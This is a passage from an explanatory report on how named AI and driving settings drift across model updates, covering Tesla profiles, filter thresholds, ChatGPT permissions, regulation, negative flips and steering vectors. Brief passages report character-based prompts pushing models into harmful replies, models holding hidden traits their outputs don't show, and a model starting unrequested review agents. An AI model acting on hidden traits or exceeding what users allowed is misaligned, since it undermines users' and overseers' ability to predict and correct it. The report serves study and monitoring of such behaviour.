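Seven personalities with two versions each would make a menu of fourteen options, which few people would want to read. The provider could avoid this by showing each older version only to people who had used it. Google did something similar in September 2026, when it limited the Gemini 2.5 models to developers who already used them.

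Pinning a label would also preserve its faults, as bringing back GPT-4o did. A provider would need to reserve the right to make safety fixes to pinned labels, and to list those fixes in its change log so that users could distinguish them from changes made as a matter of taste.

### Giving notice

Giving notice costs less than keeping two versions, but how much it helps depends on how long people need to respond. Firerun points out that a mobile app keeps the model name its developer built into it until the user installs an update. If a tenth of the remaining users install the update each week, about 66 percent would still have the old app after four weeks, which is roughly the notice Google gave for Gemini 2.5 Pro. About 41 percent would still have it after Anthropic's 60-day notice period, and about 6 percent after six months.

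A longer notice period doesn't help if the replacement lacks something the customer needs. *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* describes a family wellness app whose maker had months of warning. The app had to process its data in Canada, but the recommended newer models did not appear to be available there.

Most retirement notices give a date and a replacement but leave developers to find out how the behavior differs. Google did better on December 1, 2026, when it announced that it would start sending requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon in two weeks. It warned that Carbon can use more thinking tokens on complex tasks, which may increase costs and delays, and told developers to review their thinking level.

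These notices go to developers, though, so a person who picks "concise" in an app built on Gemini doesn't get one. They will learn that the model behind the setting has changed only if the app's developer reads the notice, works out how the change affects "concise", and tells them.

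## What changes when a setting controls risk?

If a model update makes "concise" replies longer, people lose a little time. Other settings control how much risk a system takes, such as how fast a car drives or what an assistant may do without asking. If an update changes what one of these settings means, the car could crash or the assistant could send an email that can't be unsent, and this can harm people who never chose the setting.

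Users are also less likely to notice the change, because serious mistakes are rare. Suppose an update doubles their rate from one in 10,000 uses to two. Someone who uses the setting ten times a day would still see only one every 500 days, on average. Among a million such users, the update would cause an extra 1,000 serious mistakes a day. The provider could detect that increase if it kept good records, but each user has little information about the risk except the setting's label.

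### Tesla's driving profiles

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human driver supervises. Drivers pick a named profile to set how assertively it drives, and Tesla has changed the profiles several times through software updates.

| Date | Profiles | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Chill, Average, Assertive | Average and Assertive could include rolling stops |
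| October 2024 | Chill, Standard, Hurry | Drivers could cap the speed with a percentage |
| Fall 2025 | Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry, Mad Max | The profile had more influence on top speed |
| January 2026 | The same five | Sloth became the default for new owners |

In a rolling stop, the car passes a stop sign without stopping completely. Insurance Journal (2022) linked rolling stops to Tesla's Assertive mode, but *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* (Nedelea, 2022) quotes Tesla's own descriptions, which also listed them under Average. Few drivers would guess from the word "Average" that the car might break a traffic law.

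Tesla's Standard setting shows how a description can stay the same while the behavior changes. Tesla North's *2024.32.30 Release Notes* (2024) gives the original definition as driving at normal speed and adjusting to traffic. Drivers could also set a maximum speed offset, a percentage by which the car could exceed the speed limit. With a 10 percent offset, the car could go no faster than 66 mph on a road with a 60 mph limit.

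In version 14, the scroll wheel on the steering wheel changed the profile instead of setting this offset. Tesla's release notes, copied in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* (2025), also stated that a more assertive profile now meant a higher maximum speed, but didn't give the speeds. Tesla's owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, still describes Standard in almost the same words as in 2024.

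One owner complained to the US car safety regulator that in Standard the car now often drove too fast on highways and changed lanes aggressively, according to vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11695916* (2025). The owner blamed the loss of the offset. Nobody has verified the complaint, but one would expect this behavior when a named setting replaces a number that the driver used to set.

Smaller updates may matter too. A reviewer for Teslarati found that version 14.2.1 seemed to limit Hurry to 10 mph over the speed limit on highways, and that switching from Mad Max to Hurry made the car brake abruptly. This is one driver's impression. Even if the change made Hurry safer, a driver used to the old Hurry would have had to learn how the new one behaved.

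Tesla's default profile has become more cautious, changing from Standard in an older manual to Sloth in the newer one. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) argues that a slower start lets new owners build confidence, and adds that the manual defines all the profiles for the first time.

Only one of the five definitions, the one for Sloth, refers to something a driver can check. It says that the car drives "under the speed limit", although the manual for another Tesla model says "at or below". Hurry is defined only as "faster", and Mad Max as faster than Hurry, so Tesla could raise the speed of both without changing the manual.

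The same label can also mean different things in different cars on the same day. Tesla's manual for some older cars still lists three profiles and the speed offset, so Standard has a numerical limit in those cars. When version 14 reached Australia in June 2026, The Driven listed four profiles, which did not include Mad Max.

### The recall over rolling stops

Tesla introduced rolling stops in October 2020, a year before it named the profiles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the conditions for a rolling stop. The driver had to have enabled the function in the profile settings, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph, with good visibility and no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. Every road into the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

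In January 2022, Tesla met twice with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car safety regulator. Tesla then recalled 53,822 cars and switched the function off through a software update. It knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths that the function had caused.

The Tesla recall is a good argument against promising that a risk setting will never change. Drivers had chosen the Assertive setting, and Tesla had limited its rolling stops to fairly quiet intersections. But other people at those intersections had not agreed to them, and state laws required a full stop. Drivers who liked the setting as it was therefore had no good claim to keep it.

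Recall rules required Tesla to tell owners about the change, but not before it was made. Tesla expected to start sending out the update in early February and planned to mail letters to owners on March 28.

### Regulators' questions about Mad Max

In October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for information about its Mad Max driver assistance mode, after drivers reported on social media that cars using it could exceed the speed limit. According to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025), Tesla had reposted a description of the mode weaving through traffic "at an incredible pace". NHTSA said the human driver was fully responsible for driving the car and obeying traffic laws.

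NHTSA opened a formal investigation on October 7 because of reports that Teslas using FSD had run red lights or entered lanes for oncoming traffic. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) says the investigation covers about 2.88 million cars and mentions no speed profile. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* nevertheless makes it sound like NHTSA had opened a formal investigation of the Mad Max profile.

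The investigation is still relevant to labels because NHTSA is examining whether FSD makes unexpected maneuvers that leave the driver too little time to step in. Drivers supervise partly by knowing what the car usually does, and an update that changes the Hurry profile makes that knowledge less reliable. The driver remains responsible for how the car behaves under that profile, even though Tesla can change the profile overnight.

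NHTSA can also demand a history of changes. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) told Tesla to describe every modification related to the suspected violations, including the date, the reason and Tesla's assessment of the effect on safety. It also asked about changes planned for the next 120 days. NHTSA (2026) later gave Tesla until April 13 to answer that question. The request covers responses to traffic signals, signs and lane markings, so Tesla might not have to list an update that only made Standard faster.

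### When a filter's threshold stays the same

When Google released new versions of its Gemini 1.5 models in September 2024, it changed the default setting of their adjustable content filters to off. Google wanted developers to choose the level that suited their product. But a developer who had relied on the old default would have lost that filtering by moving to the new models, without editing any filter setting.

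Setting a threshold explicitly prevents this, but it doesn't protect against a change in scoring. In a made-up example, an app for teenagers produces 100,000 replies a day, 100 of them harmful, and its developer keeps the filter at the same level through an update.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies blocked | 90 | 80 |
| Harmful replies let through | 10 | 20 |
| Harmless replies blocked | 500 | 100 |
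| Accuracy | 99.49% | 99.88% |

The new filter makes far fewer mistakes, and users will probably complain less because it rarely blocks a harmless reply. But it lets through twice as many harmful replies. The update blocks 400 fewer harmless replies and shows teenagers 10 more harmful ones, so the old filter was better if showing a teenager a harmful reply is more than 40 times worse than blocking a harmless one.

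What a level such as "block only high" blocks can also change if the filter switches between measuring the probability of harm and measuring its severity. Google's developer documentation compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first might be more likely to count as unsafe, but the second describes worse violence. A provider that wanted to keep the level's meaning stable would have to report separately how often the filter wrongly blocks content and how often it wrongly allows it, preferably for each category of harm.

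### Who decides what is low risk?

An assistant that can use a person's email, calendar and files needs rules about when to ask first. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four options for connected apps.

| Label | What ChatGPT may do without asking |
|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing |
| Allow read actions | Read information |
| Allow low-risk actions | Anything judged to be low risk |
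| Allow all actions | Any supported action |

"Always ask" and "Allow all actions" are the easiest to keep stable because they require little judgment. "Allow read actions" depends on the difference between reading and changing something, which is usually clear. "Allow low-risk actions" depends on someone's judgment about which actions count as low-risk.

OpenAI sets the general line between low-risk and higher-risk actions, and its software applies that line to each action. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need more review are sending messages or invitations, editing or deleting files, making purchases and sharing sensitive information. It gives no complete list of low-risk actions and doesn't promise to tell users if the classification changes. Even a higher-risk action only "may" require confirmation, and ChatGPT may refuse it instead.

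The wording has already changed once. In June 2026, OpenAI offered an option to ask only before important changes. Taken literally, the June wording would let an action that was neither important nor low risk, such as renaming a shared file, go ahead without approval, while the later wording would require approval. OpenAI may have intended the same threshold both times, but users can't tell from the labels.

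Suppose a user's assistant asks for approval 50 times a month, 20 of them for calendar invitations, and OpenAI then reclassifies invitations as low risk. If one invitation in a hundred has the wrong recipient, about one misaddressed invitation will go out every five months without the user seeing it first. Until the first one does, the user will notice only that the assistant interrupts less often, which feels like an improvement.

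A setting can also start to cover more kinds of information while its risk threshold stays the same. On September 14, 2026, OpenAI made new connections to ChatGPT's Health feature follow each user's general permission setting, which is "Allow low-risk actions" by default. Under that setting, ChatGPT can use connected health information when it is relevant without asking each time. If someone had chosen that option with a calendar in mind, it would also apply to medical records they connected later.

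OpenAI's reason was that more than 70 percent of Health users already allowed this. That is fair evidence of what most people want, and ChatGPT still has to ask before a sensitive action, such as emailing a training plan to a running partner. But up to 30 percent had not allowed it, and new users with the same preference now have to find the setting and change it. An unnecessary question does much less harm than an unwanted use of health data.

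Sometimes a model decides whether to approve a request. In the ChatGPT desktop app's Auto-review mode, ChatGPT itself reviews requests for access beyond its workspace, and OpenAI warns that it can make mistakes. A new model could approve different requests even if OpenAI kept the written policy the same. Anthropic offers a similar automatic mode for Claude in the Chrome browser. Claude in Chrome also has a "Skip all approvals" option, which is riskier but easier to understand because nothing checks Claude's actions automatically. Even with this option, Claude still needs approval for every action on some websites.

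The person affected by a permission setting may not have chosen it. According to OpenAI, a company's administrators can set one permission level for the whole workspace and a different one for a particular app. A notice about a changed label would have to reach employees as well as the administrator who chose the setting.

### European consumer law

The rule that comes closest to covering a changed chatbot label is Article 19 of EU Directive 2019/770, on contracts for digital content and services. It applies when a business supplies a service to a consumer over a period of time. The business may change the service beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised, but only under these conditions:

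- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
- The consumer pays nothing extra.
- The business tells the consumer about the change clearly.

If the change harms the consumer's access or use in more than a minor way, the business must also explain it reasonably in advance, in a lasting form such as an email. The consumer can then cancel free of charge within 30 days of receiving the notice or of the change, whichever is later. The consumer does not have this right if the business lets them keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still works as promised. A provider that offered a fixed version of "Standard" alongside one that changes with model updates could qualify for this exception.

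The directive covers European consumers who pay for ChatGPT. It can also cover free users who provide personal data, unless the provider uses the data only to supply the service or meet legal duties. It doesn't protect companies or developers who buy access for their business.

The directive is harder to apply to the cut in Standard's thinking time in January 2026. OpenAI could argue that Standard still delivered a balance of speed and quality, as its label promised, or that any harm was minor. A subscriber could reply that OpenAI had changed a main feature of a paid service and told users 25 days later. The directive's introduction calls for judging the harm objectively, based on what is normal for services of that type. That may help someone whose answers became measurably worse more than someone who misses a warmer tone.

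The directive was not written for behavior that varies from reply to reply, so it is unsettled how much a label's meaning must shift for the directive to apply. A subscriber would probably have a stronger case over a permission setting than over a style setting. If "Allow low-risk actions" began to include sending invitations, the subscriber could point to a specific action that the assistant used to ask about first and now takes without asking.

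### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, to show that the systems meet standards for accuracy, human oversight and other qualities before selling them. A provider has to repeat this assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented don't count.

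Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and no later than August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

On either timetable, these rules would not normally apply to a change in what a setting's label means in a general chatbot, because a chatbot for everyday questions is not a high-risk system. Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They require providers to keep technical documentation up to date for regulators and for companies that build on the models, but they don't require providers to tell users when a setting such as "Friendly" starts producing less friendly replies.

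The unsettled cases involve products built on a general model. Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and the tool requests "medium" effort from a model through an alias. The provider then recalibrates the levels, and the tool becomes less accurate. This could be a substantial modification, since the change was unplanned and may affect compliance. But the company selling the tool didn't make the change and may not know about it. The definition doesn't specify who has to make the change, so it is unclear how the two companies would share responsibility. Requesting a dated snapshot would avoid much of the problem until the provider retires that snapshot.

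### Change plans for medical devices

US rules for medical software let regulators approve changes in advance. Under a law passed in December 2022, a company can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make the changes covered by the plan without a new application for each one.

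In its December 2024 guidance on AI devices, the FDA asks a company to describe the specific changes it intends to make and to write a protocol for carrying them out. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests, the results a new version must achieve, and how users will learn about the update. The FDA also asks the company to assess the benefits and risks of the changes and explain how the protocol controls those risks.

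A hypothetical program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might have a setting called "High sensitivity". The plan might allow the company to retrain the program on scans from new hospitals, but only if that setting still catches at least 95 percent of strokes and wrongly flags no more than 15 percent of healthy patients. Under the plan, the company couldn't release a version that caught 97 percent of strokes but wrongly flagged 20 percent of healthy patients. The label could keep its meaning through many updates because the company would have set the limits before it knew the results.

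A general chatbot doesn't need such a plan, because the FDA regulates products as medical devices when they are intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Intended use depends partly on what a company says a product is for, so a health feature could be more likely to count as a device than the chatbot that contains it. OpenAI says that since September 28, 2026, users of ChatGPT's Health tab have been able to select a chart, metric or record and get a personalized explanation. Explaining a record is different from diagnosing the patient, but an answer about a worrying test result could do some of both. If the FDA treated the feature as a device, OpenAI might have to assess how changing the amount the model thinks at "Medium" affects safety, and perhaps submit a new application.

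## How can developers keep a setting's effect steady in a new model?

A change plan sets limits on what a setting may do after an update, but the developer still has to make the new model stay within them. Any developer can rewrite a prompt or choose a different effort level. Other methods change a model's weights or internal calculations, so only the company that trained the model and people who run open-weight models themselves can use them.

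### Rewriting the prompt

A developer can keep a preset's effect the same by rewording its prompt for each model. Suppose the "concise" preset is supposed to produce a median reply of 135 to 165 words, but the old prompt produces a median of 190 on the new model. The developer edits the prompt and reruns the test questions until the median is back in range. The developer then tries the new prompt on questions not used in the editing, to check that it also works beyond the test set.

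The old wording can have too strong or too weak an effect in a new model because models differ in their default behavior. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5's default style as concise and direct, but says GPT-6 Astra tends to write detailed replies with lists and tables. An instruction to be brief might therefore be unnecessary on GPT-5.5 but essential on Astra.

Recommendations differ on which prompt to start from. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends starting with the smallest prompt that accomplishes the task, then tuning it on representative examples. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) instead starts from the old prompt and looks for the version that makes the fewest errors on the new model while keeping the parts that worked. It keeps those parts because a program that edits a prompt only in response to errors can quickly overwrite important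 instructions.

Anthropic's experience favors starting with a short prompt. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that Anthropic removed over 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Those evaluations don't measure tone, though, and Anthropic had earlier discovered that a brevity instruction was doing harm only after running a broader set of tests.

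Sometimes the old prompt is good enough. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes moving an application from Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Neither people nor automatic tools produced a prompt clearly better than the one written for Haiku. With some of the automatic prompts, the model made fewer errors on the basic test, but only because it said "I don't know" much more often. On a second set of questions, its accuracy with those prompts fell. A developer who had counted only the errors on the basic test would have adopted a prompt that made the application less willing to answer.

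An instruction can also stop working. Claude Fable 5.1 normally answers without deliberating when a prompt tells it to. Anthropic warns in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* that Fable 5.2 kept thinking despite this kind of instruction unless the effort level was below medium. A "quick answer" preset that relied on the instruction would become slower. If the developer had also set a low limit on total tokens, the model could use them all on thinking and return no text. Anthropic advises deleting the instruction and lowering the effort level.

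### Choosing new effort levels

To match an effort level, a developer runs the same tasks at every level of the new model and picks the level whose result is closest to the old one. But that result includes accuracy, the number of tokens used and the time taken. In the invented example from earlier, High used 16,000 thinking tokens and got 78 percent of answers right, and a new model reached 78 percent with 6,000. If the old model produces 100 tokens per second and the new one 80, thinking takes 160 seconds on the old model and 75 on the new one.

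| | Thinking tokens | Time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model at High | 16,000 | 160 seconds | 78% |
| New model, same tokens | 16,000 | 200 seconds | 82% |
| New model, same time | 12,800 | 160 seconds | 81% |
| New model, same quality | 6,000 | 75 seconds | 78% |

If a developer matches the new model to the old one on token count, time or accuracy, the other two will differ. Even if both models ran at the same speed, so that the same number of tokens took the same time, the new model would still be more accurate. The developer could match all three only by deliberately making the new model worse.

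Time is the easiest to adjust separately, because some providers charge extra for faster output. With Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic offered a fast mode that ran at 2.5 times the normal speed for twice the price. Cost is a fourth quantity a developer might want to match, and it depends on the price per token as well as the number of tokens. Fable 5.2's output tokens, for example, cost 20 percent less than Fable 5.1's.

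Even keeping the token count the same may not keep a setting's effect steady. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) notes that Opus 4.7 has a new tokenizer. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 1.2 times as many tokens, 16,000 new tokens hold about as much text as 13,300 old ones. The guide also says that Opus 4.7 at low or medium effort outperforms Opus 4.6 at the same level, sometimes with fewer tokens.

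Anthropic says that on coding tasks, Opus 4.8 at its default, "high", uses about as many tokens as Opus 4.7 at its default, but performs better. Opus 4.7 had two defaults, "xhigh" in Claude Code and "high" in the API, and Anthropic doesn't specify which one it means. If it means the one in Claude Code, keeping the token count steady required changing the default from "xhigh" to "high". The comparison also covers only coding, so someone who uses "high" to edit essays may get a different amount of thinking from the new model.

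A matched level can bring new behavior. At higher levels such as xhigh and max, Anthropic saw Fable 5.2 start extra agents to review its own work, which Fable 5.1 had not done on the same tasks. These agents can account for a large part of a session's cost. The available levels may also be too far apart for a close match. If each level uses four times as many tokens as the one below it, a developer who needs 8,000 tokens has to choose between 4,000 and 16,000. Only the company that trains the model can move the levels.

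### Training against new mistakes

Adjusting prompts and effort levels can return an average to its old value, but individual answers may still change from right to wrong. A negative flip is a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is usually the number of negative flips divided by the total number of cases. Some researchers divide instead by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives one minus the compatibility score that Bansal and colleagues used.

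Negative flips occur even when the new model is just as accurate as the old one. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two copies of an image-recognition network trained on the same pictures from different random starting weights. Both got 78.3 percent of the test images right, but they differed on 10.4 percent of the test set. If only the first copy was right in half of those cases, replacing it with the second changes 5.2 percent of all answers from right to wrong.

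Their remedy is to make the new model imitate the old one during training, especially where the old one was right. In outline, training minimizes

loss = ordinary error + sum over examples of weight × distance between the old and new outputs

The main experiment used a weight of 6 for examples the old model got right and 1 for the rest. Several variants were tested on a small network trained to recognize 1,000 kinds of object.

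| Training method | Negative flips | Errors by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.44% | 30.29% |
| More weight on examples the old model got right, no imitation | 5.72% | 29.34% |
| Equal imitation on all examples | 3.90% | 31.12% |
| Imitation, stronger where the old model was right | 2.35% | 30.47% |
| Old and new models each a group of 16 networks | 1.70% | 25.98% |

The fourth method removed almost two thirds of the negative flips and added only 0.18 percentage points of error. Imitating the old model only where it was right worked much less well, because the new model has to learn from all the examples to reproduce the old one's behavior. Raising the weight from 6 to 21 increased negative flips to 6.94 percent, more than with no treatment. The groups of networks did best, but running 16 networks for every answer takes too much computation for most products.

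*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to language models, using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialize a model for one task. When the underlying model changes, the developer trains a new adapter as usual, then trains it further for compatibility with the old version. Wherever the adapted model predicts the correct next token in the training text, this further training pulls its probabilities toward those of the new version before this extra training. Wherever it predicts the wrong token, training pulls them toward those of the old version.

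On a multiple-choice test of how everyday situations continue, the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 had a negative flip rate of 10.27 percent. The compatibility adapter cut this rate by about 41 percent, to 6.10 percent. Accuracy also rose from 72.9 to 79.5 percent, which would reduce negative flips by itself. But total errors fell by only 24 percent, so the adapter seems to have prevented new mistakes in particular.

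The results were weaker when the new model was much better than the old one. Updating Microsoft's small Phi model from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 produced slightly more negative flips on the same test with the compatibility adapter than without it. The method also requires both models to use the same tokenizer, so it would not work unchanged for an update like Opus 4.6 to 4.7.

The problem has persisted in newer models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates of open-weight models and found negative flips in multiple-choice questions, math and programming. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs that would let a system send risky questions back to the old model. The new model's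 confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while comparing the two versions' probabilities helped more often on harder math and code. Sending questions back requires keeping the old model running, and providers retire models to avoid that expense.

Commercial models have the same problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) covers models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. The regression rate in the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash was 4.8 percent with one prompt and 11.5 percent with another. Compatibility therefore depends on the prompt as well as the models, so a provider would have to measure it separately for "Concise" and "Friendly".

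Some newer work limits the damage without retraining the whole model. *Beyond Learning* (2026) explores replacing selected inner layers of an updated model to restore abilities it has lost. This assumes that the calculations for a task are concentrated in a few layers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a system that learns to decline unanswerable questions about images, with a limit on how many correct answers it may lose. A limit suits a named setting better than a penalty does, because a provider can publish it. For "concise", a negative flip could be a question where the old reply was within the promised length and the new one isn't. The provider could promise to keep these flips below 2 percent.

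### Finding a trait inside the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait. To find one for warmth, they could have a model answer the same questions with a prompt asking for warm replies and again with one asking for cold replies, and calculate

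trait direction = average activations in warm replies − average activations in cold replies

Developers can then measure the model's activations along this direction to estimate how warm it is being. Adding a multiple of the direction to the activations should make the replies warmer, and subtracting it should make them colder. Researchers call this steering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues called such directions for character traits persona vectors. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 work showed training can push a model's character along these directions, often in unexpected ways.

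Lu and colleagues looked for the direction that separates a model's usual manner from the other characters it can play. They had three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. Each model gave 1,200 answers in each role and 1,200 as itself. This direction, the Assistant Axis, is the model's average activations in its ordinary answers minus the average across the roles it fully adopted.

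They used the axis to monitor simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual manner when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI. Ding and colleagues did find drift in programming sessions, but those sessions were far longer. The further a model was from its usual manner, the more likely it was to answer a harmful request on the next turn, though the correlation was moderate (between 0.39 and 0.52).

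To hold the models steady, Lu and colleagues set a minimum reading, τ, and corrected the activations only when they fell below it:

new activations = activations − axis × min(reading − τ, 0)

If the axis has length 1, τ is 10 and the reading is 7, the formula adds 3 units along the axis to bring the reading up to 10. A reading of 12 would stay the same. They set τ near the average reading for ordinary answers and applied the formula in several layers at once. On prompts designed to make a model misbehave by giving it a different character, this cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. They chose the layers and τ by comparing many combinations on the same tests, so the benefit on new prompts may be somewhat smaller.

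A provider could use the same technique to keep "Friendly" within a range of warmth. This would be more precise than an instruction in the system prompt, and it would respond to each reply instead of relying on the model to comply. But the provider would still have to find the right direction and range in each new model.

### Matching a direction to the next model

A direction is a list of numbers that has meaning only inside one model. A new model may use lists of a different length, and even at the same length, each number may have a different role. The safest approach is to repeat the original procedure on the new model, with the same questions and prompts, and check that the new direction has the same effect on replies.

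Lu and colleagues' results suggest that this works better for broad traits than for fine ones. The researchers compared how each model arranged the roles along its main lines of variation. On the first, which runs from fantastical characters to assistant-like ones, every pair of models had a correlation above 0.92. On the second, Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.89, but Gemma's correlation with each was below 0.61. On the third, Qwen and Llama correlated at only 0.56, and Gemma's arrangement was almost unrelated to either of theirs. These models come from three different companies, so successive models from one company may agree more closely.

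Researchers have also tried to carry a direction over without finding it again. Two models can arrange concepts in much the same way but with a different orientation, like two maps of a city that don't both have north at the top. With enough landmarks that appear on both maps, one can work out the rotation and use it to place everything else. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) applies this method to models. It finds the rotation R that makes

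sum over shared concepts of |R × direction in model A − direction in model B|²

as small as possible, then uses R to carry over concepts that played no part in the fitting. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) uses a set of shared texts as the landmarks. It averages a trait's direction over several models and rebuilds it in a new one, without needing examples of the trait from the new model.

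How well a transfer works depends on the trait and on how closely the models are related. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports successful transfers within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families, even between models of different sizes. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), a transferred direction could make a model reply in some languages but not others, and the results were weaker for instructions about format. A setting like "concise", which is largely about the form of a reply, may therefore transfer poorly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared directions for ten traits in Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated models, and found that they worked most reliably on text from the model they came from.

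Transfer looks most promising when one model descends from another. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows a trait, naming owls, through successive generations of models. The difference between a tenth-generation model's activations and the original's gave a direction that made the original name owls, even without the context that the tenth-generation models needed to name any. A model can therefore have a trait that its replies don't show, and a provider might detect it by monitoring the direction. But the test counted only owls, so the direction may also have changed other preferences.

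A developer who updates a model by training it further can probably reuse a direction, at least as a starting point. For a newly trained model, finding the direction again would be wiser. These experiments involved concepts, languages and simple traits, so we don't yet know how well either approach preserves a menu setting such as "Friendly" across real product updates.

### What a close match can cost

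Keeping a new model close to an old one can sacrifice some of the improvement. In one of Yan and colleagues' experiments, the new network was larger and learned from more data. With ordinary training, it misclassified 23.81 percent of images, including 3.56 percent that the old network had classified correctly (negative flips). When it was trained to imitate the old network, negative flips fell to 2.44 percent, but total errors rose to 27.90 percent. Imitation therefore prevented about 1.1 negative flips per 100 images but added about 4.1 errors overall. That could be worthwhile if users know exactly which answers to check, but probably not if they check at random.

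The trade-off between compatibility and accuracy is worst when the old model was poor. Phi 1 got only 3.4 percent of a set of school math problems right. Making Phi 1.5 compatible with it lowered the newer model's accuracy from 30.0 to 27.0 percent and barely reduced negative flips. Echterhoff and colleagues question whether compatibility is worth pursuing in such a case.

Imitation can also pass on old faults. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that when both models are wrong, it is better for the new one to make the same mistake, because users may have learned to cope with it. This makes sense for a harmless quirk, but the same training could also preserve a prejudice, and they did not test whether it does.

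Preserving one quality of a model doesn't protect the others. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) notes that Yan and colleagues' method reduces negative flips but was not designed to preserve robustness, a model's resistance to inputs altered to fool it. An updated image classifier could keep its old correct answers and still become easier to attack.

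Steering has a similar problem, because the directions for different traits overlap. Suppose the directions for warmth and agreement each have length 1 and a similarity of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Moving a model 2 units along warmth then also moves it 1 unit along agreement. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* reports that these overlaps predict the side effects of steering toward a word. Before adjusting "Friendly", a provider could therefore check whether the change is likely to make the model agree with users too readily and, if so, subtract the part of the warmth direction that overlaps with agreement. The replies might then seem less friendly to people who had taken the agreement for warmth.

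## How could a setting's continuity be tested and certified?

A developer who has retuned "Concise" for a new model still has to show that the setting behaves closely enough to the old version. A continuity test therefore has to show that any change falls within a limit chosen beforehand. The detectors of silent change covered earlier can't do this, because they only show that something has changed.

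### From a label to a measurement

The provider starts by writing down what the label promises, which means choosing one of the possible senses of "the same". Suppose it promises that "concise" replies will keep their length to within 10 percent. For each prompt, it can measure

change = log(new length) − log(old length)

Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so a reply that grows from 50 words to 55 counts the same as one that grows from 200 to 220. A tolerance of 10 percent becomes 0.095, the natural logarithm of 1.1. Replies can then be up to 10 percent longer or about 9 percent shorter.

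Most labels imply more than one requirement. People who choose "concise" presumably still want correct answers, so the provider also needs to measure accuracy. *Test Before You Deploy* calls a list of such requirements a production contract. In its example, a company that uses a model to write software might require more than 95 percent of the database code to pass its tests, all structured output to have a valid format, and no security violations. The company checks each category separately and holds back an update for review if any category misses its threshold. The paper proposes that customers write these contracts because providers don't publish them, but a provider could write one for each label in its menu.

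The prompts should resemble what people ask with that setting on, which may differ from what they ask otherwise. The provider should finalize the prompts before seeing any of the new version's replies, then give the same prompts to both versions. Comparing the two replies to each prompt greatly reduces the number of prompts needed, because reply length usually varies far more between prompts than between versions. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) studied models shrunk to reduce running costs and found that pairing replies this way cut the number of test questions needed to about a quarter.

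The scoring method has to stay fixed too. In one of Singh's checks, changing the rule for extracting the final answer from each reply raised a model's measured accuracy from 23.2 to 56.6 percent, although the replies were identical.

A frozen set of prompts can also serve as a regression test. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning it whenever the model or the prompt template changes.

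### Why finding no difference is not enough

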